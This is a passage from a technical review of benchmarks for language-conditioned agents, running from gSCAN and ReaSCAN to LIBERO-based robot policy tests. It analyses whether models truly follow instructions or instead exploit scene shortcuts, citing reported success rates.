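On the red-square split, the LSTM was right only 8.5% of the time when the command was "the red square", about half the rate of a random choice among six objects. A score this far below chance suggests that the network had learned to avoid red squares, because they were always the wrong answer in training. Ruis and colleagues instead explain that the network could not compose a meaningful representation of an object it had never had as a target, but that failure alone should produce a score near chance. The Messenger agents that applied memorised roles to new games also scored below chance.

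A second experiment supports this explanation. GECA, a method that creates extra training examples by swapping fragments between existing ones, produced nearly 84,000 examples with a red square as the target, but none of their commands called it "red". After training with these examples, the network was right 98% of the time when asked for "the red square". Although the phrase never appeared in its training commands, the network had learned that red squares could be targets.

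The results on yellow squares fit this explanation less well. Yellow squares had been targets during training, in commands that did not mention their colour, yet the network trained with GECA averaged only 35% on them, again with a standard deviation of 39 points. Ruis and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to associate yellow squares with commands that do not mention colour.

### ReaSCAN's distractors

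Wu and colleagues built ReaSCAN to make more of the command necessary. Its commands can describe the target by its relation to other objects, and it has four kinds of distractor, each aimed at a different way of ignoring part of the command. Suppose the command is "walk to the red circle that is in the same row as a blue square", and the grid looks like this:

| Row | Objects | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
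| 1 | Red circle, blue square | The target and the object that identifies it |
| 1 | Green circle | Attribute distractor: fits if the agent ignores "red" |
| 3 | Blue circle, red square | Isomorphism distractor: fits if the agent swaps the two colours |
| 5 | Red circle | Relation distractor: fits if the agent ignores everything after "circle" |
| 6 | Yellow cylinder | Random distractor |

The blue circle in row 3 makes word order matter. An agent that ignores word order cannot tell whether to go to a red circle beside a blue square or a blue circle beside a red square.

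An agent can still sometimes succeed without using every part of a ReaSCAN command. Wu and colleagues give an example with 13 objects, in which the agent has to push the "big green object" that is inside a red box and in the same row as a blue cylinder. The grid has three green objects of the largest size. One is inside a red box but not in a row with a blue cylinder, another is in a row with a blue cylinder but not inside a red box, and only the target meets both conditions, so the agent has to use both clauses. But it could ignore "big green", because no other object of any colour or size meets both conditions, except the blue cylinder itself. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot include enough distractors to make every part of every command necessary.

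Qiu and colleagues made a similar extension to gSCAN. If the target is a blue square next to a red circle, the grid also contains another blue square elsewhere, so the agent has to use the relation to tell them apart. Their transformer scored 94.7% on ordinary commands with such relations, but 49.6% when the target was a yellow square, which was never a target in training.

### How far the scores fell

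The table compares four networks on gSCAN and ReaSCAN. The graph network comes from *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN with Language Conditioned Embedding* (2020). In *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose* (2022), Sikarwar, Patel and Goyal adapted the transformer by Qiu and colleagues to make GroCoT. The figures are the percentage of commands each network carried out exactly.

| Network | Ordinary commands, gSCAN | Ordinary commands, ReaSCAN | Yellow squares, gSCAN | Yellow squares, ReaSCAN | Red squares, gSCAN | Red squares, ReaSCAN |
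|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 97.7 | 74.5 | 55.0 | 50.4 | 23.5 | 14.7 |
| Graph network | 98.6 | 97.1 | 99.1 | 92.3 | 80.3 | 42.1 |
| Transformer | 99.9 | – | 99.9 | 96.7 | 99.3 | 58.9 |
| GroCoT | 99.9 | – | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.9 | 93.1 |

The ReaSCAN figures for ordinary commands have been corrected. According to the dataset's code repository, *Reason SCAN*, the original test sets for these commands may have included exact copies of training examples, which inflated the published scores.

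The LSTM did much worse on ReaSCAN's ordinary commands too, so its low scores on the held-out splits are partly due to longer commands and fuller grids. The graph network still completed 97.1% of ordinary commands, but its score on red squares fell by almost half. The transformer had nearly solved the red-square split on gSCAN but scored only 58.9% on ReaSCAN's version.

On the yellow-square split, the graph network lost only seven points and the transformer three, as one would expect of networks that were already using both words on gSCAN. ReaSCAN mainly exposed a weakness on the other split, where the target had only ever been a distractor.

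Scores on ordinary gSCAN commands poorly predict scores on the yellow-square and red-square splits. Qiu and colleagues removed the connections their transformer's encoder uses to compare the command with the grid. The model still carried out 96.7% of ordinary commands, but its scores fell to 31.4% on yellow squares and 32.4% on red ones.

### One layer that adds up matches

GroCoT's scores of 99.6% and 93.1% came from modest changes. Sikarwar and colleagues gave the network the row and column of each cell, and let it process the command and the grid separately between the layers that compare them. They also corrected ReaSCAN's encoding, which added the descriptions of an object and a box together when the object stood in the box's top left corner. A network could not tell which colour and size belonged to the object and which to the box. This correction alone raised the original transformer's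 score on red squares from 58.9% to 70.7%, so some of its errors had come from ambiguous input.

The published scores may be slightly too high, because Sikarwar and colleagues chose their final model using a validation set that contained a few examples from each held-out split. This favours versions that happen to do well on the held-out combinations.

Most of GroCoT's errors came from choosing the wrong object. *Think before you act* (2020) had already divided gSCAN into two tasks, identifying the target and getting to it. When Sikarwar and colleagues added the target's position to the command, GroCoT scored 99.9% on every held-out split of ReaSCAN. The same help made almost no difference on two gSCAN splits. GroCoT still scored 0% when the target lay to the south-west, a direction missing from its training, and 23% when it had to pull an object while spinning. Those failures come from producing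 unfamiliar sequences of actions, so they are little evidence of whether the network understood which object the command meant.

To see how a transformer combines a colour with a shape, the researchers made a simpler task, RefEx, in which the network only has to point to the cell containing, say, the red cylinder. A transformer with a single layer and a single attention head solved it, including combinations it had not met in training. The score it gives to cell *i* is approximately

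L*ᵢ* ≈ 2 + Σ α*ᵢⱼ* s*ⱼ*, summed over the words *j* of the command.

Here α*ᵢⱼ* is the attention from cell *i* to word *j*, and s*ⱼ* is the amount that word contributes. Their product is large when the word fits the object in the cell and small otherwise. A red cylinder gets two large terms, a blue cylinder or a red circle gets one, and a green square gets no large terms. The network picks the cell with the highest score. The same calculation works for new combinations because each word contributes independently. Commands that also mention a relation to a second object need at least two layers.

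RefEx also includes objects that were never the answer in training. In one split, green squares appeared in training only as distractors, and in another, red circles did not appear at all. The single-layer network scored 100% on both, but for the green squares it did so only after Sikarwar and colleagues changed the training data. Objects that appeared only as wrong answers were apparently harder for the network than objects missing from training.

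### A test that training could not prepare for

GroCoT's worst result on ReaSCAN was 27.3%, on a split that tests nested descriptions. Training commands include "walk to the red square that is in the same row as a blue cylinder and in the same column as a green circle", where both clauses describe the red square. The test commands replace "and" with a second "that is". The second clause then describes the blue cylinder, so the target may be a different red square.

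Sikarwar and colleagues argue that this test is unfair. In the training commands, whatever follows "that is" or "and" always describes the first object, so nothing in the data indicates that the two expressions work differently. A network can therefore treat the second "that is" as another "and" and still fit every training example. GroCoT did this. When the researchers changed the second "that is" back to "and", its answers stayed the same in 93% of cases.

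They then added nested commands to the training data and tested the network on commands with one more level of nesting. It scored 85.6%. The low score on the original split was therefore mostly due to the training data, which didn't determine what "that is" means. A network trained only on ReaSCAN has no other way to learn the phrase, whereas a person already knows it from elsewhere.

### Language models and matching words

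Sikarwar and colleagues also tested the language models GPT-3 and Codex on a text version with a three-by-three grid. When the grid used the same words as the command, so that "red circle" appeared in both, Codex found 95% of the objects and GPT-3 found 65%. The researchers then replaced the words in the grid with invented ones, such as "dax" for red, and gave the models 30 examples to learn the meanings from. Codex's score fell to 25% and GPT-3's to 30%. These figures are rough because there were only 20 test questions, and both models are long out of date, but the drop shows that the task is much easier when an agent can match identical words. The game RTFM allows the same shortcut.

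*Can LLM find the green circle?* (2023) tested language models on 500 examples from each of ReaSCAN's held-out splits. It also gave them text descriptions of the grid that listed the objects' attributes. Success in that format requires combining words, but not learning what they refer to. Among methods trained on ReaSCAN itself, *NeSyCoCo* (2024), which combines a neural network with symbolic reasoning, beat earlier non-symbolic methods on new combinations of objects, relations and clauses, and was competitive with them on the colour and shape splits.

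### What a high score proves once distractors compete

A score on a held-out combination split is meaningful only when compared with what an agent could score using fewer words. In gSCAN's yellow-square split, an agent could score about 61% using the colour alone. If every grid contained another yellow object and another square, an agent that read only one of the words could score at most 50%, so a score of 70% would be enough to show that an agent used more than one.

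With such distractors in place, a score close to 100% shows that the network uses both words and can apply them to a pairing it has not met in training. The score does not show whether the network uses words that aren't needed to tell the target from the distractors, like "big green" in the published ReaSCAN example. The result also depends on an input that lists colour and shape separately, so the network can combine two words by doing little more than adding two matches. Sikarwar and colleagues note that natural images do not separate an object's attributes in this way. This difficulty and the choice of distractors both affect the 2026 robot tests that recombine familiar instructions.

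## 2023–2026: Robot benchmarks that can be passed without the instruction

Unlike the networks tested on gSCAN, a robot policy has to work from camera images and control an arm. Researchers often test such policies on LIBERO, a collection of simulated household tasks. On three of its four commonly used task suites, a policy that never receives an instruction can succeed almost as often as one that does.

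### How LIBERO matches scenes to tasks

*LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark for studying lifelong learning, in which a robot learns one task after another without forgetting the earlier ones. It has 130 tasks, each with a written instruction and 50 demonstrations that people recorded by steering the simulated arm. An episode succeeds once certain conditions hold, such as a drawer being open with a bowl inside it.

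Three suites of ten tasks each vary one thing:

- **Spatial.** The robot always has to put a bowl on a plate. There are two identical bowls, and the arrangement of objects changes from task to task.
- **Object.** The robot has to pick up and place a different object in each task.
- **Goal.** The objects and their positions stay the same, and only what the robot should do with them changes.

The fourth suite, Long, contains ten longer tasks.

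Changing the arrangement or the objects also changes the camera image. In Spatial, the instruction specifies which bowl to take, but the target bowl is always the same in a given arrangement, so a policy can learn to pick it from the image. Lian and colleagues describe the three suites other than Goal as having one task per scene. Goal, which Liu and colleagues intended as a test of knowledge of movements, has ten equally common tasks in the same scene, so it is the only one of the four suites in which a policy needs its instruction.

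### Two early signs

Liu and colleagues' own experiments hinted at the problem. They trained a policy on Long using instructions encoded by three language models, then replaced each instruction with a label such as "Task 5". The policy scored 0.30 to 0.35 with the real instructions and 0.33 with the labels, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines learning and remembering. The researchers infer that the policy used the encoded sentences only to tell the tasks apart, much as hashes were used in the text adventures. But the scenes in Long already distinguish the tasks, so the policy may have ignored even the labels. A version with no label would have tested this.

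VIMA-Bench is a set of simulated tabletop tasks whose prompts contain pictures in place of some nouns. In *Investigating the Role of Instruction Variety and Task Difficulty in Robotic Manipulation*, Parekh, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024) replaced the words with nonsense but kept the pictures. In the easiest test, which changed only the positions of objects, the most successful of four policies scored 82.7% with normal prompts, 56.7% with random words and 50.8% with random strings of letters. All four did better than chance, and the researchers conclude that the policies inferred the task from other cues.

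One of those cues was in the prompt itself, because its pictures still showed which objects to use. The nonsense also kept the same number of words or word pieces, which may have helped a policy recognise a familiar sentence pattern. When Parekh and colleagues masked the words instead, the same policy scored 36.3%. All three conditions removed the words' meaning, so the result depended heavily on what replaced them.

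### Training a policy without instructions

Lian and colleagues trained two versions of a VLA built on the vision-language model Qwen3-VL, one with instructions and one with images only. They trained each version on all four LIBERO suites together and tested it on 500 episodes per suite. The table shows success rates in per cent and includes their figures for OpenVLA, an older open-source policy that receives instructions.

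| Policy | Spatial | Object | Long | Goal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL policy, with instructions | 97.8 | 98.8 | 92.0 | 97.4 | 96.5 |
| Qwen3-VL policy, images only | 90.2 | 99.6 | 86.0 | 9.8 | 71.4 |
| OpenVLA, with instructions | 87.4 | 88.4 | 53.7 | 79.2 | 76.5 |

The 9.8% score on Goal is consistent with the predicted one in ten, given a sampling error of about 1.3 points. It also suggests that the vision-only policy was good at the tasks. If it attempted one task per episode, it would choose the requested task a tenth of the time, so it had to complete nearly every task it chose to score 9.8%.

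The vision-only policy beat OpenVLA on the other three suites, with a 32-point margin on Long. A high score on these suites is therefore evidence of good vision and motor control, but not of following instructions. Averaging all four suites hides this, because a policy that fails nine times in ten on Goal can still average above 70%.

The instruction may have helped a little on Spatial and Long, where the gaps of 7.6 and 6.0 points are larger than sampling error would explain. It may have helped the network distinguish tasks with similar-looking frames, or made the tasks easier to learn. The gaps could also reflect chance differences between two separately trained networks.

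Lian and colleagues also tried to measure directly how much uncertainty the images in Goal leave about the instruction. When the fine-tuned policy predicted the instruction from the images, its average loss was 8.51 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). But ten equally likely instructions leave only ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats of uncertainty in the whole sentence, so most of the loss must come from the network being bad at predicting text. The researchers observed that the network could no longer hold a coherent conversation after robot training. The loss is therefore a poor measure of how ambiguous the scenes are.

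The same team repeated the comparison on the tabletop tasks of RoboCasa, in which a simulated humanoid performs tasks such as putting a can in a drawer and closing it. Over 24 tasks with 50 episodes each, the policy with instructions succeeded 47.8% of the time and the vision-only policy 44.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. The differences were larger within some groups of tasks. The policy with instructions led by 58.5% to 42.0% on the four tasks that started from a plate, but trailed by 39.2% to 44.8% on the five that started from a tray. Instructions may therefore matter for some of these tasks, even though the overall averages are close.

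### Removing the instruction from a trained policy

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, used the quicker method of blanking the instruction at test time. They took the official LIBERO versions of three VLAs, all trained with instructions: OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA; π0, the policy that Xing and colleagues had used in their viewpoint experiment; and its successor π0.5. The success rates, in per cent, were:

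| Policy | Instruction at test time | Spatial | Object | Long | Goal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Normal | 97.6 | 98.4 | 94.5 | 97.9 | 97.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | None | 83.2 | 98.2 | 85.0 | 10.0 | 69.1 |
| π0.5 | Normal | 98.8 | 98.2 | 92.4 | 98.0 | 96.9 |
| π0.5 | None | 68.2 | 56.6 | 71.6 | 10.2 | 51.7 |
| π0 | Normal | 96.8 | 98.8 | 85.2 | 95.8 | 94.2 |
| π0 | None | 28.0 | 26.8 | 15.6 | 3.4 | 18.5 |

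Unlike Lian and colleagues' retraining result, which is about the benchmark, these results are about policies that people use. However, those policies were probably not trained on blank instructions.

Without its instruction, OpenVLA-OFT scored within two points of the policy that had never received instructions on every suite except Spatial, where it scored seven points lower. It evidently relies on the scene when the instruction is missing. It does use instructions on Goal, where it succeeded 97.9% of the time with them, which no policy could do without telling the ten tasks apart. Blanking the instruction cannot show whether the policy would obey an instruction on Spatial that conflicted with the usual task for that scene.

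π0 learned the same benchmark and lost most of its success without the instruction. If it had learned to disregard its text input, blanking the text would have changed nothing. Redundant instructions in the training data therefore do not force a policy to ignore them. Srikanth and Rudinger had found the same for models that judge pairs of sentences.

The size of π0's drop in success rate is a poor measure of how much it depended on the meaning of its instructions. On Goal, a policy that did not know which of the ten tasks to do, but still carried out one of them competently, would succeed about 10% of the time. π0 succeeded only 3.4% of the time, so the blank input probably disrupted its behaviour in other ways too. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifier-free Test-Time Sampling for Vision-Language-Action Models* that removing an input from a policy that has never trained without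 it often leads to unintended actions. π0.5 may have had a milder form of this problem. It scored 10.2% on Goal, as expected, but only 56.6% on Object, where the retrained policy scored 99.6% from the scene alone.

A policy could also react to missing text without distinguishing one instruction from another. Blanking the instruction alone cannot rule this out for π0 on Spatial, where every scene has its usual instruction. LIBERO-CF, a benchmark in which Fang and colleagues replace the instruction, provides more direct evidence. In its spatial tasks, π0 was the most likely of the three policies to reach for a newly named object.

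Occasionally leaving the instruction blank during training would make blank instructions a familiar input, but it would also change the policy being tested. When Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 this way, it became worse at following new instructions.

Recording what a policy does without its instruction is more informative than counting successes. Fang and colleagues plotted where π0.5 grasped in 50 trials of a pick-and-place task. With no instruction, it still grasped mostly around the object it had learned to pick up in that scene. This suggests many of its successes without instructions came from repeating the scene's usual task.

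*VoLo* (2026) reports a similar test of π0.5 on ten new tasks made by combining LIBERO tasks. With an empty instruction, the policy met 30% of the conditions for success, about the same as with a literal description of the steps. The paper concludes that the policy follows the same trajectory whatever the instruction. Equal scores don't establish this, because different movements can meet the same share of conditions. The version of π0.5 that Fang and colleagues tested also succeeded 98.0% of the time on Goal, which a policy that always moved the same way in the same scene could not do. More likely, the policy tells familiar instructions apart but gains little from unfamiliar ones.

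### The disagreement over SimplerEnv

*Rephrase Before You Act* (2026) describes SimplerEnv, also called SIMPLER, as a set of simulated copies of real robot set-ups. Its most common version has four tasks: putting a spoon on a towel, a carrot on a plate, a green block on a yellow one, and an eggplant in a yellow basket. Policies usually train on recordings of real robots, such as BridgeData V2, and run in these simulated scenes for the first time during the test.

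Researchers appear to disagree about whether these tasks require the instruction. Lian and colleagues trained a vision-only policy on BridgeData V2 and another set of real recordings. It succeeded in almost no SimplerEnv episodes, while the same type of policy with instructions succeeded in 55.2%. But Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) write in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* that policies can often complete the standard tasks without instructions, citing Jang and colleagues.

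Jang and colleagues' method samples several possible actions and picks the one in which the policy seems most confident. It estimates confidence by comparing the policy's normal predictions with those the policy makes when part of the input is missing. On SimplerEnv, the best results came from leaving out the readings of the robot's own position rather than the instruction. The researchers' explanation is that the policy had already memorised how to pick up and place objects without instructions. They did not report a success rate without instructions.

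This plausibly explains a design choice, but it is weak evidence about the benchmark. The method raised the average success rate only from 46.9% to 50.3%. During the extra training for SimplerEnv, Jang and colleagues sometimes hid the robot's position from the policy but never hid the instruction, so the policy got no practice acting without one. Park and colleagues also cite Lian and colleagues for the claim, but the successes without instructions in that paper come from LIBERO and RoboCasa, and its SimplerEnv result is evidence against it.

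Lian and colleagues' result doesn't prove that the tasks need instructions either. They argue that the vision-only policy fitted the training data reasonably well by using cues such as lighting and background, then failed because the simulated scenes lacked those cues. As evidence, they cite its training loss of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the policy with instructions. But that loss is more than 60% higher, and even a small difference in loss can accompany a large difference in success. Two other explanations also fit the near-zero success rate. The instruction may have been informative in these recordings, so that a policy without it never learned to choose between tasks, or the policy may have learned movements that did not transfer to the simulator.

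SimplerEnv differs from LIBERO mainly in where the policy trains. A LIBERO policy has seen the test scenes, or very similar ones, with their usual tasks, so it can memorise what to do in each. A SimplerEnv policy has never seen the test objects, such as a spoon and a towel, in that setting, so without an instruction it has to guess the task. A person could do this easily, because few tasks would make sense with those objects. A policy trained with instructions might also guess correctly if the instruction were blank at test time, because it had learned from many other scenes that small objects usually go on or into larger ones. Lian and colleagues trained their policy without instructions, so its failure does not rule this out.

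The two claims are therefore compatible. A vision-only policy trained on real recordings can fail on SimplerEnv even if a normally trained policy could often succeed there without the instruction. Testing the second claim would require running a normally trained policy on the four tasks with a blank instruction, and then with a different instruction in the same scene, such as moving the towel instead of the spoon. Park and colleagues responded by building a version of the benchmark in which the instruction contains a condition for success that the images do not show.

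Jang and colleagues say that a policy cannot determine the right action in RoboCasa without its instruction, but Lian and colleagues' vision-only policy came within about three points of the one with instructions. Lian's result may not apply to the version of the benchmark that Jang's team used, which had 24 kitchen tasks of several types, including opening and closing things. Lian's team used the 24 tabletop tasks with the humanoid. Jang's team reported no success rate without instructions for the kitchen tasks either, so their statement about RoboCasa is untested.

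## 2025–2026: Changing the instruction while the scene stays the same

Since 2025, researchers have tested robot policies by giving them an ordinary instruction for a different task in a familiar scene, which avoids the ambiguity of a blank instruction. The most informative tests record both which task the robot attempted and whether it succeeded.

### Two modified versions of LIBERO

In October 2025, two teams published harder versions of the LIBERO robot benchmark. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) varied the objects' appearance and starting positions, the surroundings and the instruction. Some of the new instructions were paraphrases, such as "grab" for "pick up". Others set a new task by naming a different object or action that appeared somewhere in the training data.

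OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 handled the paraphrases about as well as the original wording, with average success rates of 82% to 98% on each suite. But no policy succeeded in more than 4% of episodes on any of the new tasks.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the policies had memorised sequences of movements and did not understand their instructions. The near-zero scores are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because each new task changed the set of objects as well as the instruction. OpenVLA and π0 also failed almost every time when the researchers moved the objects and left the instruction alone, so even a policy that understood the new instruction might have failed because the scene had changed.

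In one example, the instruction was to put salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers replaced it with gibberish, the robot still put the dressing in the basket. When they kept the instruction but put alphabet soup where the dressing had been, the robot reached for the soup. In another example, the robot could put a bowl on the stove or turn on the stove when asked to do either, but failed when one instruction asked for both. Both single tasks are from the Goal suite, where the scene is always the same, so the robot must have used the words to choose between them.

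Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten policies under seven kinds of change. Rewriting the instruction in richer language lowered success by 25.3 points on average, the second-smallest effect of the seven. OpenVLA-OFT lost only 15.6 points. To find out whether OpenVLA-OFT understood language well or ignored it, the researchers replaced the target in the instruction with another object in the scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and recordings showed that the policies still tended to go for the original object. This is better evidence of a scene shortcut than the LIBERO-PRO scores because it includes what the robots did when they failed.

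### Counting the old task as well as the new one

Fang and colleagues made that record systematic in LIBERO-CF, which gives counterfactual instructions in LIBERO's scenes. It has 50 tasks in four suites:

- **CF-Spatial** (15 tasks) asks for objects that were only background in training.
- **CF-Object** (10 tasks) asks for a different object from the usual one.
- **CF-Long** (10 tasks) sets longer tasks with new targets.
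- **CF-OOD** (15 tasks) asks for objects that the policy did not see when it trained on LIBERO.

The benchmark scores each episode in two ways. The grounding rate is the share of episodes in which the gripper touches the target object, and the success rate is the share in which the robot completes the task. Fang and colleagues calculated both for the task in the instruction, which they call faithful behaviour, and for the scene's original task, which they call biased. They ran 50 episodes per task. The average results over the four suites, in per cent, were:

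| Policy | Touched the named object | Touched the old target | Completed the new task | Completed the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 83.6 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 28.8 | 63.0 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 | 65.6 | 13.2 | 60.9 |
| X-VLA | 37.3 | 56.1 | 13.8 | 39.3 |

A robot can touch both objects in one episode, so the two grounding rates can add up to more than 100%. All four policies completed the old task far more often than the one in the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT completed the old task in almost four out of five episodes.

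The averages don't show how widely results differ between suites. The next table gives success rates in the form new task/old task.

| Policy | CF-Spatial | CF-Object | CF-Long | CF-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1.1 / 80.7 | 0.0 / 97.6 | 0.2 / 54.4 | 0.1 / 81.7 |
| π0 | 34.4 / 19.1 | 0.0 / 45.0 | 1.1 / 63.1 | 2.7 / 52.9 |
| π0.5 | 24.4 / 56.9 | 5.8 / 66.8 | 15.8 / 50.4 | 6.9 / 69.6 |
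| X-VLA | 3.2 / 58.9 | 0.0 / 50.2 | 47.6 / 9.1 | 4.4 / 38.8 |

π0 followed the instruction more often than the scene in CF-Spatial, and X-VLA did so in CF-Long. Neither completed a single new task in CF-Object. A policy can therefore use its instruction in some scenes and ignore it in others, and a single score for how well it follows language would be misleading.

Fang and colleagues then removed the old target from the CF-Spatial scenes and gave the same instructions. Average success for OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5 rose from 20.0% to 40.0%, and the grounding rate rose from 39.0% to 64.4%. The old target had evidently been drawing the robots away from the named object. But the improvement doesn't prove that the robots then followed the words, because with one object fewer, a robot that ignored its instruction would also be more likely to touch the named object by chance. To rule this out, the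 researchers would have to ask for several different objects in the reduced scene and check that the robot's choice changed with the request.

### Wrong choice or poor handling

Some of the failures come from a lack of motor skill. On the new tasks, π0.5 touched the named object in 30.8% of episodes and completed the task in 13.2%. It therefore succeeded in roughly 43% of the episodes in which it touched the object, compared with 93% on the old tasks. It was clearly worse at handling objects it had not practised with, although some of the contacts may have been accidental.

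In 69% of episodes, π0.5 did not touch the object the new task required, so it would have failed those episodes even if it had completed every task whose object it touched. Poor skill could also explain some of these failures. A policy might recognise the tomato sauce but, having learned no movement for reaching it, fall back on the movement it knows. The simulated results cannot show whether this happened or the policy ignored the instruction.

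Tests on a real arm come closer. Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 with 20 demonstrations of one task in each scene and, in most scenes, one demonstration of each of two alternative tasks. The alternatives were rare in training rather than entirely new. The researchers varied the object positions at random and ran ten trials per instruction.

In one scene, three identical white cups stood in a row, and the robot had mostly practised picking up the middle one. It went to the middle cup eight times out of ten when asked for the left cup, and seven times when asked for the right. It lifted the middle cup in all 15 of these trials. The cups need the same grip, so a lack of skill probably doesn't explain most of these failures.

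The robot chose correctly far more often among three soda cans of the same shape than it did with the cups. It had mostly practised with Coke, but when asked for Sprite or Fanta it went to the correct can in 19 of 20 trials and lifted it in 12. When asked for a tube of Pringles, it chose correctly eight times but picked the tube up only twice. In both cases, most failures came from handling the object rather than choosing it. Ten trials are too few to measure small differences, but the gap between 15 wrong choices out of 20 with the cups and one out of 20 with the cans is large. The policy may have linked brand names to cans more easily than it linked "left" to a position.

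The robot made different errors on longer tasks. It had practised putting an apple on a tray and then a banana. When the instruction reversed the order, it often still placed the apple first. When the instruction mentioned only the apple, it often added the banana too. A test that checked only whether the apple ended up on the tray would have counted that as a success.

### Instructions that contradict the scene

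In all these tests, the robot could have done what the instruction asked. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring Linguistic Grounding in VLA Models via Train-Free Attention Recalibration*, gave instructions that no robot could carry out. Their benchmark, ICBench, leaves the scenes of 30 LIBERO tasks unchanged and alters a few words in one of four ways:

- It gives the object a false attribute, so that "pick up the black bowl" becomes "pick up the white bowl" where there is no white bowl.
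- It gives the destination a false attribute, such as "on the black plate" where the plate is another colour.
- It does both.
- It replaces the spatial relation with an impossible one, such as putting a wine bottle under a cabinet instead of on it.

The researchers tested π0, π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT on three suites and counted how often each policy completed the original task anyway. The rate was at least 90% in 31 of the 36 combinations of policy, suite and type of contradiction. The lowest rate was 76.4%, for π0 on Goal tasks with an impossible spatial relation. Their Linguistic Grounding Score is the success rate with normal instructions minus the success rate with contradictory ones. OpenVLA-OFT's scores were between −1.4 and 7.8 points, so the contradictions had little effect on its success rate.

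Zhang and colleagues argue that a policy that uses its instruction should fail or do nothing when the instruction contradicts the scene. That standard is reasonable for placing a bottle somewhere it cannot go, but more doubtful for the white bowl. A person asked for a white bowl in a kitchen with only black ones might ask what was meant, or might assume the speaker misspoke and hand over a black one. The better choice depends on how serious a mistake would be. Fetching the wrong bowl wastes a few seconds, whereas picking up the wrong chemical could be dangerous.

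Asking for clarification would often be best, but these policies can't ask because they only output arm movements, and they have no examples of declining because they learned from demonstrations of completed tasks. ICBench shows that they do not stop when an instruction makes no sense, but it can't show that they would ignore a request they could fulfil. On Goal, for example, OpenVLA-OFT completed the original task 97.8% of the time when the instruction gave the object a false attribute. It needs the instruction to choose among Goal's ten tasks, so it must have used the rest of the sentence and disregarded the wrong adjective.

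A policy that became erratic whenever it met an unfamiliar phrase would also get a good grounding score, because it would fail when the instruction contradicted the scene. After Zhang and colleagues adjusted π0's attention to strengthen the instruction's influence, a real robot given contradictory instructions hovered or closed its gripper on nothing. They interpret this as the policy detecting the inconsistency, but a policy whose movements had been disrupted could behave the same way. Putting a white bowl beside the black one would remove this ambiguity, because the robot could then carry out the instruction correctly.

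### When rewording does harm

When Fei and colleagues reworded the instructions, the ten policies they tested lost 25 points on average. A policy that ignored its instruction would have lost nothing, so this result is evidence against their conclusion that policies tend to ignore instructions completely. Several later studies also found large effects from changes that preserved the instruction's meaning.

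In *When Does Language Matter?*, Dong, Han and colleagues (2026) translated LIBERO's instructions into nine other languages. OpenVLA-OFT's average success rate fell from 97.1% in English to between 50.8% in Arabic and 65.3% in French. π0.5's fell from 96.9% to between 55.4% in Korean and 61.2% in French. Translation errors probably didn't cause these drops, because when the researchers translated the instructions back into English, the policies' predictions matched those for the original instructions 98–99% of the time.

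The translations did the most damage where the policies needed the instruction to identify the task. The Goal suite alone accounted for between half and two-thirds of each drop. Both policies fell from about 98% success on that suite to between 6% and 17%, close to the 10% expected from guessing the task. On the Object suite, where each scene has its usual task, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 97.6% of the time in French and 97.8% in Spanish.

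Dong and colleagues also found that the words mattered much more at some moments than at others. For each step *t* of an episode in English, they calculated

*r*ₜ = *g*ₜ(language) / (*g*ₜ(vision) + ε),

where each *g* is the average amount by which a slight change in one kind of input would change the robot's action, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A high *r*ₜ means that the action depends heavily on the instruction compared with the images. Steps with a high ratio tended to be those where a translated instruction most changed the network's internal state.

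The researchers then examined 100 failures with translated instructions and recorded the first unrecoverable error in each. It occurred while moving towards the target in 53 cases and while grasping in 18. This fits the idea that the instruction matters most when the robot is choosing where to go. However, counting only the first such error favours early actions, because a robot that heads for the wrong object has already failed before it can make a mistake in placing the right one.

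A training experiment provides stronger evidence. When Dong and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on Chinese instructions using only the half of the steps with the highest ratios, it reached 85.5%. It reached 86.8% when trained on all steps and 44.9% when trained on a random half.

Paraphrasing instructions in English can also lower success rates. LIBERO-Para is a benchmark of 4,092 paraphrases of the Goal instructions. According to *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), 870 change the wording of the action, 259 change how the object is described, and 2,963 change both. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) tested recent policies on these paraphrases without further training and found success rates from 51% to 82%. The three policies in LIBERO-PRO had averaged 93% to 98% on paraphrased Goal instructions. LIBERO-PRO has only three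 paraphrases per task and tested different policies, but the contrast suggests that success depends on how much the new wording differs from the original.

In *LIBERO-X*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained five policies on scenes with an average of six tasks each, so that the scene alone would no longer identify the task. Changes to the objects and layout had already reduced average success to 11.5% before the instructions were rephrased in the hardest test. Rephrasing them lowered it by about three more points, which was more than a quarter of the remaining success.

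People also surround requests with other talk. Moskalenko, Pugacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Bring the Apple, Not the Sofa*, collected paraphrases from crowdworkers and separately added irrelevant text before or after the original instructions. The success rates of π0, in per cent, were:

| Instruction | Goal | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.5 | 97.5 |
| Paraphrased by a person | 78.5 | 89.7 |
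| With 3–5 unrelated words | 77.9 | 94.8 |
| With 3–5 words about where another object is | 55.6 | 85.9 |
| With 7–10 unrelated words | 44.8 | 84.9 |

Each figure comes from 150 episodes, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. Like the translations, every addition did more harm on Goal than on Object. Short remarks about other objects did more harm than unrelated remarks of the same length. Some policies responded to the irrelevant words instead of the instruction. π0 picked up a cup when a long irrelevant phrase came before or after the instruction to turn on the stove. A different policy, in a simulated house, had to find a lid but went to search the sofa after the text mentioned an apple there.

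### Fragile to wording, insensitive to meaning

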